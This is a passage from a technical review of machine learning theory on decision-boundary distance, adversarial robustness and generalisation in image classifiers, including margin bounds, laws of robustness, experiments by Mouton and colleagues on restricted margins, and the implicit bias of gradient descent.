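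How much of the data can fall in such empty cells depends on how many cells there are. With far more examples than cells, any cell that holds a substantial share of the data almost certainly contains an example. Xu and Mannor's theorem makes this precise. With K cells and n examples, the difference between training and test error is at most

√((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ))/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The general theorem allows the loss to vary by up to some amount within a cell, and adds that amount to the bound. With 50 balls, ten classes and 50,000 examples, K is 500 and the bound is about 0.12.

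The number of cells rises very quickly as the distance γ shrinks. Sokolić and colleagues assume that the data lie on a smooth surface inside the input space. The dimension of this surface, k, is called the intrinsic dimension and is the number of independent ways in which the data vary. The number of cells then grows like (1/γ)^k. When k is 2, halving the distance multiplies the count by 4 and doubles the bound. When k is 20, it multiplies the count by 2²⁰, about a million, and the bound by 2¹⁰, about a thousand. Bringing the bound back to its original value would then take about a million times as many training examples.

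The bound is also weak in absolute terms. If the constant that describes the size of the surface is ten times γ, ten classes in 20 dimensions need about 10²⁷ cells, and the bound stays above 100% until there are more examples than cells. The linear bound gave 0.2 with a similar ratio and 10,000 examples because it assumed a flat boundary, whereas the cell argument allows a boundary of any shape that stays far enough from the training inputs.

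The cell argument also depends on the smallest distance in the training set, so a single training input near the boundary determines γ for all of them. Raising the average distance may not help, as Yan, Guo and Zhang point out in *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (2019). They show that, for a linear classifier that separates two equally large classes, maximising the average distance makes the boundary perpendicular to the line between the two class means, however close that brings it to individual inputs.

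Yan and colleagues also warn that "robustness" in Xu and Mannor's sense differs from adversarial robustness. Xu and Mannor's definition compares the loss on a training example with the loss elsewhere in its cell, and it involves no attacker. A test input in a cell without training examples may lie next to the boundary without violating the definition.

To apply the theory to a real network, we must show that the loss varies little within a cell, and one way to do this is to limit the weights. If the absolute weights entering each unit add up to at most α and each unit's activation function has slope at most β, the loss of an L-layer network varies by at most α^L β^L γ within a cell. *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) notes that this bound does not depend on the number of neurons per layer. It does depend on the number of layers, and with α = 2, β = 1 and ten layers, the bound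 is 1,024γ.

Sokolić and colleagues avoid the dependence on depth by using the network's Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which its outputs change with its inputs. If the spectral norm of the Jacobian stays small near the training inputs, the distance to the boundary has a lower bound that does not worsen with depth or width. This better supports the premise that γ is large, but it does not change the number of cells.

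### Bounds on robust error

A network's robust error (100% minus its robust accuracy) can be low on the training set but high on the test set. Yin and colleagues give the example of a CIFAR-10 network with about 96% robust accuracy on the training set and 47% on the test set, a robust gap of 49 percentage points.

Yin and colleagues define adversarial Rademacher complexity to analyse this gap. It uses the same coin flips as before, but replaces each score with the worst one an attacker can produce within the budget. Against a linear classifier, an L-infinity attacker with budget ε lowers the score margin of every input by ε‖w‖₁. If ‖w‖₂ is at most 1, ‖w‖₁ can be as large as √d, where d is the number of values in an input. The attack can therefore add as much as ε√d/√n to the complexity. Yin and colleagues prove that the adversarial complexity is never below the clean one or a constant times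 ε√d/√n.

The bound under L-infinity attack therefore depends on the number of input values, d, unlike the clean bound. Limiting ‖w‖₁ instead of ‖w‖₂ removes this dependence. Yin and colleagues also cite a case from Schmidt and colleagues, in which a classifier has to separate two round Gaussian clouds of data. A fixed number of training examples is enough for clean accuracy in any dimension, but robust accuracy needs a number that grows like √d.

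For deep networks, the worst-case attack has no simple formula, so for a long time researchers could not prove a robust generalisation bound as good as the one for clean inputs. In *Bridging the Gap*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved one that matches an earlier version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound, except that it replaces B, the length of the longest training input, with the length of the longest attacked input. This length is at most B + ε for an L2 attack and B + ε√d for an L-infinity attack. They conclude that the complexity of standard and robust generalisation is nearly identical.

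This leaves the large robust gap unexplained. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of at most √3,072, or about 55.4. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 adds at most 1.7 to that, or 3%. A 3% larger complexity term cannot explain a 49-point gap. The gap would have to come from larger weights or from smaller score margins under attack, unless the bounds are too loose to show its cause.

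PAC-Bayes bounds arrive at the same B + ε in another way. They add random noise to the trained weights and ask how much noise the network tolerates before any score moves by a quarter of γ. A network that tolerates a lot of noise gets a smaller complexity term, because training did not have to fix its weights very precisely. Noise in the weights moves the scores roughly in proportion to the length of the input, so the clean bound contains B. An L2 attack can lengthen the input to B + ε:

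clean complexity term ∝ B √C / (γ√n)

robust complexity term ∝ (B + ε) √C / (γ√n)

C depends on the network's depth, width and weights, and smaller logarithmic terms are omitted. With B = 10 and ε = 0.5, the robust term is 5% larger. An early version of the bound, in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018), covered three specific gradient attacks and had an extra factor for those attacks that could make it much looser. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) builds on a later version that drops this factor and covers the worst perturbation within the budget.

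These theorems bound robust error, which is the probability that some allowed perturbation causes a mistake. Their training term is the share of training inputs whose score margin an attacker can push down to γ or below. Clean error cannot exceed robust error, so a bound on robust error also bounds clean error, but only weakly. For the same network and the same γ, the clean PAC-Bayes bound has a smaller radius and a training term that is no larger, so it is at least as tight, apart from constants.

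The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean error of 12.7%, but any correct upper bound on its robust error must be at least 54.2%, so such a bound is of little use for predicting clean error. A theorem about robust error can therefore support the claim that adversarial training carries over to attacked test inputs, but it gives no reason to expect higher clean accuracy.

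### Bounds above 100%

A bound on an error rate is vacuous when it exceeds 100%, which often happens for large networks. For example, a network with ten layers of spectral norm 2 each has a product of norms of 1,024. If the data radius is ten times the threshold γ and there are 50,000 examples, the complexity term is 2 × 10 × 1,024/√50,000, or about 92, even without the correction factor and with the constant from the linear bound. This bounds the error rate at 9,200%. The bound would become informative only if the score margins were hundreds of times larger.

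Nagarajan and Kolter raised a deeper objection, which von Berg, Fono and colleagues summarise in *The Price of Robustness* (2026). Bounds of this type hold for every network in a class at once, so the worst-behaved network determines the complexity term. Training by stochastic gradient descent seems to find networks that behave well on a large scale but have tiny irregularities, and these can make any analysis of this kind fail. If so, sharper constants would not fix the bounds.

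One reply is to give up the guarantee and use the bound for comparison. Bartlett and colleagues divide each score margin by the complexity from their theorem and compare the distributions of the results, so an unknown constant multiplying every value does not affect the comparison. The normalised margins were much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, and larger for CIFAR-10 than for CIFAR-10 with random labels. But those for CIFAR-100 were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, although CIFAR-100's labels, unlike random ones, have real structure to learn. Used in this way, the normalised margin is an empirical predictor that has to be tested in experiments on test accuracy.

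### Stable classifiers and the number of parameters

Von Berg and colleagues give another reply, which assumes more about the data. They define the class stability of a classifier as the average L2 distance from an input to the nearest input with a different prediction. The average covers the whole data distribution, whether or not the predictions are right. Class stability therefore has the faults of mean distance described earlier, and "stable" in this result does not mean that every input, or even most inputs, lie far from the boundary.

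Their assumption about the data is isoperimetry. It requires that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 take nearly the same value on almost all inputs, with typical deviations of about √(c/d), where c is a constant of the distribution. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy it. For a finite set of classifiers that all have stability above S, and under mild conditions on the shape of their regions, von Berg and colleagues prove

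complexity ≤ constant × max( 1/√n, (1/S)√(cp/(nd)), 2 exp(−dS²/(8c)) )

Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. It plays the role of the number of parameters and is at least n. Halving the stability doubles the middle term in any dimension, whereas in the cell argument halving the distance multiplies the bound by a thousand when k is 20. The improvement comes from the assumption about the data and a limit on the number of classifiers.

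Von Berg and colleagues derive a law of robustness for classification from this bound. The original law, by Bubeck and Sellke, concerns functions with continuous outputs. It states that a function can fit noisy data closely and still be smooth only if it has on the order of nd parameters, far more than the n or so needed for fitting alone. A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so its Lipschitz constant is useless, and rescaling its scores changes their Lipschitz constant. The law for classification therefore uses average boundary distance instead.

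Their law applies when even the best classifier in the set has some minimum error, for instance because some labels are wrong. Any classifier that fits the training set clearly better than that minimum has an average distance of at most about √(p/(nd)), apart from constants and a small floor. With as many parameters as examples (p = n), this bound is about 1/√d. Keeping the average distance from shrinking as d grows takes around nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million. If the intrinsic dimension is the relevant one and equals 20, this falls to one million. The constants are unknown, so these figures are orders of magnitude at best.

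Extra parameters are necessary for stability under these assumptions, but the proof does not show that they are sufficient. A large network can still have a decision boundary very close to the data, and ordinary training usually produces one.

The isoperimetry assumption also limits how stable a useful classifier can be. The signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, has Lipschitz constant 1, so under this assumption it is nearly the same for almost all inputs. If the average distance is much larger than √(c/d), almost all inputs lie on one side and get the same label. A classifier that splits a single isoperimetric cloud of data into equal halves can have an average distance of only about 4√(c/d), however many parameters it has. High stability is compatible with useful classification only if the data form several clouds, for example one for each class.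 Von Berg and colleagues mention that their framework extends to such mixtures, and that extension matters more for the distance claim than the basic theorem does.

Real networks pose a further difficulty because their weights are continuous, which makes the set of possible classifiers infinite. The usual solution is to treat networks with nearly equal weights as nearly the same classifier, but boundary distance alone does not justify this. For example, the score w × tanh(x) has its boundary at x = 0 for any non-zero w, but moving w from slightly above zero to slightly below it flips every label. Von Berg and colleagues therefore switch to the average of the absolute score divided by its Lipschitz constant, which in the two-class case is the average certified radius from the previous section. So for ordinary networks, even this theory of boundary distance relies on a normalised score margin,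 which is only a lower bound on the distance.

Von Berg and colleagues do not settle whether Nagarajan and Kolter's objection applies to their bounds. They report that average distance and test accuracy both rose with network width in their experiments.

Without isoperimetry, the law becomes much weaker. Wu and colleagues proved a version for any bounded data distribution, in which the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order n^(1/d). For 50,000 examples, this is 1.7 when d is 20 and 1.004 when d is 3,072. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined how this version relates to robust generalisation, which Bubeck and Sellke had left as an open problem. It found the same order, n^(1/d), for all functions with a given Lipschitz constant taken together. For only those functions with small loss, the limit also depended on the size of the attack.

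Their work includes a simple inequality for predictions with squared error. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², and a function with Lipschitz constant L has training error E, then under attacks of size ρ

robust gap ≥ σ² − (√E + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.25, E = 0.04 and Lρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. A smooth function that has fitted the noise keeps a low error on attacked training inputs, but its error on new inputs cannot fall below the noise level. If the function is steeper, with Lρ = 0.3, the attack can raise the training error to the noise level as well, so the guaranteed gap falls to zero even though the test error is no better.

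## Whether boundary distance predicts test accuracy

The bounds for deep networks are mostly too loose to show which of two networks will do better on new images, so researchers have turned to experiments. Some compare many trained networks and check whether those with a larger boundary distance have higher test accuracy. Others train networks to have a larger boundary distance and check whether accuracy rises. A correlation across trained networks supports the distance claim only indirectly, because the claim is about what happens when training moves the boundary.

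### Early experiments on deep networks

In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues trained networks with a penalty for every training image closer to the decision boundary than a chosen distance. They estimated each image's distance to the boundary by applying the linear formula to the network's gradients. They also applied the penalty at hidden layers. Each hidden layer turns an image into a list of numbers (its features), and the image's hidden margin is the size of the smallest change to this list that changes the label.

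Mouton's doctoral thesis, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), reports that the penalty made networks harder to attack and helped them generalise better when some of the training labels were wrong. With ordinary labels, the average margin grew measurably, but test accuracy was not significantly better than with the usual loss.

Jiang and colleagues (2019) measured margins in convolutional networks without trying to enlarge them. They took the hidden margins of many training images at three evenly spaced layers and summarised each layer's distribution with five numbers: the three quartiles, a lower limit and an upper limit. A linear regression on these numbers accurately predicted the generalisation gap, even for networks not used in the fit.

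Hidden margins are hard to compare between networks. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying one layer's weights by 100 and dividing the next layer's by 100 leaves every output unchanged but makes the hidden margin between those layers 100 times larger. Jiang and colleagues therefore divided each margin by the overall spread of the layer's features. Distances in input space don't need this correction, because networks trained on the same dataset share the same inputs. But a successful regression on hidden margins does not show that distance in input space, where the attacker acts, is related to accuracy.

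### A test on 550 networks

Earlier studies disagreed on whether more accurate networks have greater input-space robustness. According to Mouton's review, Su and colleagues compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were easier to attack, while Rozsa and colleagues compared eight and found that they were harder to attack.

*Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) used a larger and more varied collection of networks from Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning, a competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2020. The organisers supplied 550 trained image classifiers in eight tasks. All the networks in a task were trained on the same dataset, but settings such as depth varied. Entrants had to rank the networks in each task by generalisation gap, using only the networks and their training data. Since every network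 had reached nearly the same training loss, close to zero, this was essentially the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

For each network, Mouton and colleagues averaged the L2 boundary distance over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. They compared the ranking by mean distance with the ranking by test accuracy, using Kendall's τ. The average τ over the eight tasks was 0.24, so the two rankings agreed on about 62% of pairs of networks, compared with 50% by chance. In two tasks τ was negative, so networks with a larger mean distance tended to be slightly less accurate.

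Measurement error is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor result. The distances were linear estimates, but when Mouton and colleagues measured them more accurately with DeepFool, which keeps stepping until it reaches the boundary, the correlation with test accuracy was weaker.

### Perturbations that leave the data manifold

Photographs occupy only a small part of the input space, because most lists of 3,072 colour values look like static. The data manifold is the surface on which realistic inputs are assumed to lie. An on-manifold perturbation turns one realistic input into another, for example by making the stroke of a handwritten digit slightly thicker. An off-manifold perturbation produces an input the data source would never generate. Test accuracy depends only on inputs the source generates, but an attacker can use any perturbation within the budget.

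Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) used generative models to approximate the manifold of each class and found, as Mouton and colleagues recount, that most adversarial examples leave the manifold of the original image's class. For example, the pixels at the border of an MNIST image are black in every training image, so a network can be very sensitive to changes in them without making any mistakes on ordinary digits.

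Two linear classifiers can have the same test accuracy but very different boundary distances. Suppose the true class is the sign of x₁, and x₂ is zero in all real data, like a border pixel. A classifier with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (1, 10), both with no bias term, give every real input the same score, so their test accuracy is identical. But the input (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the first classifier's boundary and 1/√101, or about 0.1, from the second's. Training on real data would not correct the weight of 10, because that weight's gradient is zero whenever x₂ is zero.

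In deep networks, the distance to the boundary also varies greatly with direction. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues (2020) found that the boundary is far away along directions that don't help to tell the classes apart and close along directions that do. This need not conflict with the border-pixel example, where the boundary was close along a useless direction. A pattern can help to separate the classes and still produce an unrealistic image when an attacker adds it to the wrong photograph. The nearest point on the boundary could therefore lie off the manifold, along a direction the network has learned to use.

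### Distance along the main directions of the data

If off-manifold directions hide the relationship between distance and accuracy, leaving them out should reveal it. Mouton and colleagues did this with principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in the input space and orders them by how much the training data vary along each one. They kept only the first few components and searched for the boundary within the flat subspace that these span around each image. This gives a restricted distance, which they call the constrained margin. For a network with scores f, a true class i and a rival class j, the linear estimate is

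restricted distance ≈ (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖P(∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x))‖₂

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input, and the rows of the matrix P are the retained components, each scaled to length 1. Multiplying by P discards the part of the gradient outside the subspace. If all components are retained, the formula gives the ordinary estimate. In the example with weights (1, 0) and (1, 10), retaining only the first coordinate gives both classifiers a distance of 1, which matches their equal accuracy.

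To get closer to the true boundary, Mouton and colleagues applied the formula repeatedly, in a modified version of DeepFool:

1. Starting from the training image, estimate the restricted distance to the boundary with every rival class.
2. Move a quarter of the estimated way towards the nearest of these boundaries, staying within the subspace.
3. Reset any value outside the range of the dataset to the nearest value allowed.
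4. Repeat until the score gap stops shrinking, the distance changes by less than 0.01 or the search reaches its limit of 100 steps.

Mouton and colleagues chose the number of components by plotting the variance of each one on a logarithmic scale and finding the bend in the curve. This gave between three and eight components, compared with thousands of input values for CIFAR-10. They chose this rule using tasks 1 to 5 (there is no task 3) and kept tasks 6 to 9 for testing. The calculation took one to two minutes per network on an Nvidia A30 graphics processor.

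The table gives Kendall's τ between each mean distance and test accuracy.

| Task and dataset | Ordinary distance | Restricted distance | Hidden margin, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 2: SVHN (house numbers) | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 4: CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 5: CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
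| 6: Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 7: Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 8: Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | −0.12 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| 9: CIFAR-10, with augmented images | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

Restricted distance had an average τ of 0.66, so it put about 83% of pairs of networks in the right order. It did better than ordinary distance in seven of the eight tasks, and better than first-layer hidden margins in six. Hidden margins also depend heavily on which layers are used. Averaging them over all layers lowered the mean τ from 0.51 to 0.42.

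Mouton and colleagues also checked whether the leading components were responsible for the improvement. They measured distances within successive groups of ten components, starting with the first ten. The correlation with accuracy gradually weakened in later groups, and in task 1 it became negative. In a separate test, they added components to the subspace until it covered the whole input space, and the correlation fell to that of ordinary distance.

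The mean distance also fell quickly after the first few groups. It was small for components from about the 100th to the 1,000th, along which the data vary only moderately. These directions may therefore explain part of the networks' vulnerability to attack, and why the ordinary distance predicts accuracy so poorly. Beyond the 1,000th component, the search often failed to find a boundary within the allowed range of values, so the results there are hard to interpret.

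### Where restricted distance fails

Restricted distance did worst in task 5, where its τ was 0.23 with five components. Adding components raised τ to at most about 0.4, with 270 components. In task 4, which used the same dataset and the same five components, τ was 0.67. The networks in task 4 had batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's features during training, and those in task 5 did not. So the same directions in the data can be informative about test accuracy for one family of networks and much less so for another.

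Principal components are also a crude approximation of the data manifold. They are straight lines, whereas the manifold is probably curved, and the method selects them without using class labels. A brightness direction can rank highly because brightness varies a lot between photographs, even if it is unrelated to their class. A subtle pattern that separates two classes might have too little variance to be included.

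Another problem is that the relationship between restricted distance and accuracy can vary with depth. In task 1, networks with two convolutional layers and networks with six each showed a relationship, but not the same one. Combining such groups can even reverse the correlation. Suppose three shallow networks have distances of 4, 5 and 6 and accuracies of 70%, 72% and 74%, while three deep ones have distances of 1, 2 and 3 and accuracies of 80%, 82% and 84%. At each depth, τ is 1. Together, the six networks form 15 pairs, of which 6 are in the right order and 9 in the wrong order, so τ is −0.2. The separation between depths in task 1 was much milder, since the overall τ was still 0.80. Mouton and colleagues saw some effect of depth in tasks 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9.

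In tasks 5 and 7, no single setting explained the weaker correlation. But no network in these tasks combined a large restricted distance with low accuracy, or a small one with high accuracy. Mouton and colleagues suggest that a larger restricted distance may always help generalisation, even when other factors affect accuracy. The pattern is consistent with this, but they did not test it by training networks to have a larger restricted distance.

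### Wrong labels, noise and network width

Mouton's thesis also includes a more controlled experiment, in which the networks within each group differ only in width and random initialisation. The MNIST networks had one hidden layer of between 100 and 10,000 units, and the CIFAR-10 networks were small convolutional ones. Mouton trained some networks on clean data and others on data in which some images either had a random wrong label or were replaced with random noise but kept their labels. The corrupted share was 20% for MNIST and 10% for CIFAR-10. Almost every network fitted its training set perfectly, including the wrong labels. Mouton then used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the boundary point nearest to each of 10,000 training images per network.

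In every group, wider networks had larger mean distances and better accuracy on held-out images, so ordinary boundary distance predicted accuracy when only width varied. This helps explain why studies disagree, because the competition's networks differed in several settings at once.

Wrong labels reduced the boundary distance of the mislabelled images and also reduced that of the correctly labelled images in the same training set to a large extent. One cause is that, in a network that fits its training set, no image can be farther from the boundary than from the nearest image with a different label. A mislabelled 3 among correctly labelled 3s therefore forces the boundary into a region that would otherwise belong to one class.

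This geometric limit explains only part of the result. The measured distances were about a tenth of the limit, and a linear fit on the limit accounted for only 17% of their variation in an MNIST network and 11% in a CIFAR-10 network. Wrong labels barely changed the limit for most CIFAR-10 images.

The images of pure noise also had small boundary distances, but they had little effect on the distances of the clean images, especially in wide networks. On MNIST they also had little effect on accuracy. Such images would therefore lower a mean distance that includes them without making the network noticeably worse at recognising digits. Mouton concludes that comparing mean distances is sound only if the training sets contain similar proportions of ordinary, mislabelled and unusual images. The noise in this experiment was extreme, but real datasets also contain mislabelled and unusual images.

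Hidden margins were less consistent. In the MNIST networks, they shrank as width and accuracy increased. Most of this decline disappeared without the correction for feature spread, so the correction may have caused it.

### How far the boundary is in other directions

The shortest distance to the boundary describes the boundary at only one point. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the distance in up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions from each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They first searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then repeatedly searched for the shortest one perpendicular to all those already found. They also sampled random directions between these and searched along each for the boundary.

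Paiton and colleagues found all 50 perpendicular perturbations for every CIFAR-10 image, so the boundary near an image cannot be a single flat surface. The shortest path to a flat surface meets it at a right angle, and any direction perpendicular to that path runs parallel to the surface and never reaches it. The boundary must therefore either bend around the image or have several pieces nearby, perhaps belonging to different rival classes.

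The distance grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, with most of the increase in the first few. For the ordinary ResNet-50, a perturbation of L2 length 0.25 reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 1.9% in the closest direction and to 10.5% in the tenth. The adversarially trained version, trained on perturbations of L2 length up to 0.5, started at 90.8%. Its accuracy fell to 79.9% in the closest direction and did not fall in the fourth to tenth directions. Adversarial training had thus increased the distance to the boundary in many directions, not only the closest.

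The results for random directions are less complete, because Paiton and colleagues counted only boundary points within the valid range of pixel values. For the ordinary network, this left as few as 40% of the sampled directions. The excluded points are probably farther away on average, so the reported distances may understate the distance to the boundary in a typical direction of the subspace.

To see whether architecture mattered, Paiton and colleagues repeated the measurements on a larger network, a WideResNet-70-16. With ordinary training, the two architectures had similar boundary distances even though their test accuracies differed. With adversarial training, the larger network had somewhat longer distances, but distances differed far more between ordinary and adversarial training than between architectures. Four CIFAR-10 networks, each trained once, are too few to establish a correlation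 between distance and accuracy.

Adversarial training also made the boundary flatter near CIFAR-10 images. Within the subspaces the search found, the adversarially trained network's boundary was more curved on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

### Boundary thickness and boundary volume

Boundary thickness, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2020, depends on how quickly a network's predictions change near the boundary. To measure it, researchers draw many lines, each from an input in one class to an input that the network assigns to another. The thickness is the average length of the part of each line where the difference between the two class probabilities is within a chosen range, such as 0 to 0.75.

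Thickness can change without the boundary moving. Suppose a two-class network's logit gap rises by 1 for each unit of distance along the line. Under softmax, the probability difference reaches 0.75 when the gap is about 1.95, so the thickness is about 1.95. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces the thickness to about 0.195, although every input keeps its label and its boundary distance. Like the raw score margin, thickness is therefore a reliable comparison only between networks with comparable score scales. Yang and colleagues found evidence linking thickness to adversarial robustness, but this does not establish a link with clean accuracy.

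Boundary volume measures how much boundary there is in a given region. For inputs with two values, the boundary is a curve and its volume is the curve's length. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, estimate it by sampling random points and counting those within a small distance ε of the boundary. The points within ε of a smooth boundary form a thin layer around it, and Weyl's tube formula from 1939 gives the size of this layer as approximately

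size of the layer ≈ 2ε × boundary volume

In a square with sides of length 1, a straight boundary from one side to the other has length 1, and about 2% of random points lie within ε = 0.01 of it. For a winding boundary three times as long, the share is about 6%, provided that its bends are not too tight. These percentages stay easy to estimate by sampling in high dimensions, and they are closely related to boundary distance because they give the share of random points whose distance is at most ε.

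Burfitt and colleagues expected better networks to have simpler boundaries and therefore less boundary volume. They trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with dropout, which switches off a random share of units at each training step. They varied this share from 0 to 50% in the last hidden layer and trained ten networks at each setting. For each network, they measured boundary volume in small cubes around the training images and around boundary points between training images of different classes.

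In the convolutional networks, the volume around the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On MNIST with the Adam optimiser, for instance, the minimum was at 30% dropout and the best accuracy at about 40%. So the expected relationship held near the data, but not midway between classes, where the volume generally increased with dropout even while accuracy was improving.

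The fully connected networks gave less consistent results. On MNIST, the volume near the training images was smallest at about the dropout rate that gave the best accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, that volume kept falling as dropout increased, and the best accuracy coincided with a peak in the volume between classes. Burfitt and colleagues describe the common pattern as one of the two volumes reaching a turning point near the best accuracy. This is weak evidence, because both curves are noisy and a peak or trough in either one counts as a match.

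Some choices in the experiment also make the results harder to interpret. In most of the series, networks with more dropout trained for longer, so the effects of dropout and training time are hard to separate. Burfitt and colleagues used smaller cubes for the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks because larger ones gave unclear results. They also located the boundary with a one-step attack, which can miss nearby boundary points and underestimate the volume. The attack works poorly where gradients are close to zero, and they saw such gradients more often after long training.

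### Correlation and the effect of moving the boundary

A correlation between boundary distance and accuracy can arise because both depend on something else. In Mouton's experiment, widening a network increased both distance and accuracy. The larger distance may have caused the higher accuracy, but the extra width could also have increased each separately.

The competition's scoring method partly addresses this problem by using conditional mutual information, which measures how much information a predictor provides about the generalisation gap once the values of chosen training settings are known. A predictor that only reflected a network's depth would score zero in a comparison that held depth fixed. On the four held-out tasks, restricted distance averaged 27.0, compared with 22.9 for the winning entry and 23.6 for the best later method that Mouton and colleagues knew of. On task 5 it scored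 only 5.1, while a hidden-margin method from the winning team scored 34.6. Restricted distance therefore carries some information about generalisation beyond the recorded settings, though the amount varies by task. Both could still depend on a common cause that the settings don't capture, such as how strongly a network relies on unstable features of the training images.

Training that deliberately moves the boundary tests the distance claim more directly, and so far the results are less favourable to it. Elsayed and colleagues increased the average margin without a significant gain in accuracy on ordinary data. In Paiton and colleagues' pair of ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training moved the boundary much farther away, but clean accuracy was 4.4 percentage points lower. Both interventions targeted the nearest boundary in any direction, which may not help accuracy. For example, reducing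 the second weight to zero in the classifier with weights (1, 10) makes the boundary distance ten times larger but changes no predictions on real data.

Testing whether restricted distance causes better generalisation would require a different intervention. It would vary the distance to the boundary along the leading components, while keeping the distance in other directions as constant as possible, across networks with the same architecture, data and training loss. If accuracy rose with restricted distance, that would support the distance claim, but only for directions in which real images vary. A network with a large restricted distance could still be easy to attack, because an attacker can also change images in other directions.

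## Which margin ordinary training enlarges

Ordinary training doesn't explicitly reward a distant boundary. Yet after a classifier fits its whole training set, gradient descent keeps changing the weights, often in ways that enlarge a margin. This is an example of implicit bias, a training algorithm's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. In a linear classifier, the margin that grows is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training input. In a neural network, it is the parameter margin, which can grow even while the boundary moves closer to the data.

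### Linear classifiers

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied logistic regression on data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. The weights never converge, because lengthening them always lowers the loss, but their direction converges to that of a support vector machine, which maximises the smallest L2 distance to the boundary. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) restates the result for almost all separable datasets, any starting point and any bounded step size.

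This happens because the logistic loss is about e^(−s) for a large score margin s, and an input's influence on the next step shrinks at the same rate. Suppose two training inputs of equal length lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. When the weight vector has length 10, their score margins are 10 and 20, so the nearer input has e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much influence. As the weights grow, the direction of the weight vector comes to depend almost entirely on the nearest inputs.

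Convergence is very slow, because the direction improves only logarithmically with training time. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why it can help to keep training after the training error reaches zero, even while the loss on held-out data rises. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) combines the result with margin bounds to explain why logistic regression generalises. For linear classifiers, then, ordinary training favours a large distance to the decision boundary, in line with the distance claim.

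### Homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to a large family of networks. A network with parameters θ and output Φ is homogeneous of order L if, for every positive c and every input x,

Φ(cθ; x) = c^L Φ(θ; x)

A three-layer ReLU network without bias terms has order 3, so doubling all its weights multiplies every score by 8. The parameter margin removes this effect. It is the smallest score margin divided by ‖θ‖^L, where θ is the vector of weights and L is the network's order.

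Once the training loss is low enough to guarantee that every training input is classified correctly, a smoothed version of the parameter margin never decreases again. The difference between the smoothed and actual versions shrinks to zero. Lyu and Li also prove that the direction of the weights approaches stationary points of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to a score margin of at least 1 on every training input

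Solving this problem is equivalent to maximising the parameter margin. A stationary point, or KKT point, satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution. These conditions guarantee the largest possible margin for a linear classifier, but for a deep network a stationary point may not even be a local optimum.

For ReLU networks, the theorem covers only gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The version for ordinary steps requires a smooth network. The theorem also assumes homogeneity, which bias terms usually break, although Lyu and Li also saw the margin grow in a network with bias terms.

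The theorem also guarantees little about boundary distance. Dividing the parameter margin by a suitable Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the distance, but the bound can be tiny. In a convolutional network trained on MNIST at a constant learning rate, the parameter margin was only about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell brought it to about 0.0012. However, Lyu and Li found that longer training noticeably increased L2 robustness on both training and test images, so the parameter margin and the boundary distance can grow together.

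### A larger parameter margin and a closer boundary

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that the two can also move in opposite directions. Their simplest example has d training inputs, each of length √d along its own coordinate axis, with half of them in each class. Two networks fit these inputs using one hidden ReLU unit per input. In network A, the unit for input xⱼ has weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. In network B, it has weights xⱼ/d and no bias. The output adds the units for positive inputs and subtracts those for negative ones. The results for d = 400 are:

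| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Score margin on every training input | 1 | 1 |
| Squared length of all parameters | 804 | 401 |
| Parameter margin | 1/804 | 1/401 |
| L2 distance from a training input to the boundary | 10 | at most 1.41 |

Both networks have order 2, so the parameter margin is the score margin divided by the squared length of the parameter vector. Network B's parameter margin is twice as large because it has shorter weights and no biases. But the biases in network A keep 399 of the 400 units off at each training input, and no perturbation shorter than 10 can turn any of them on. In network B, the same units are exactly at the point of turning on. Raising the 200 coordinates that belong to negative inputs by 0.1 each, a change of length 1.41, makes each of the 200 corresponding units output 0.005, and together these outputs cancel a positive input's score of 1.

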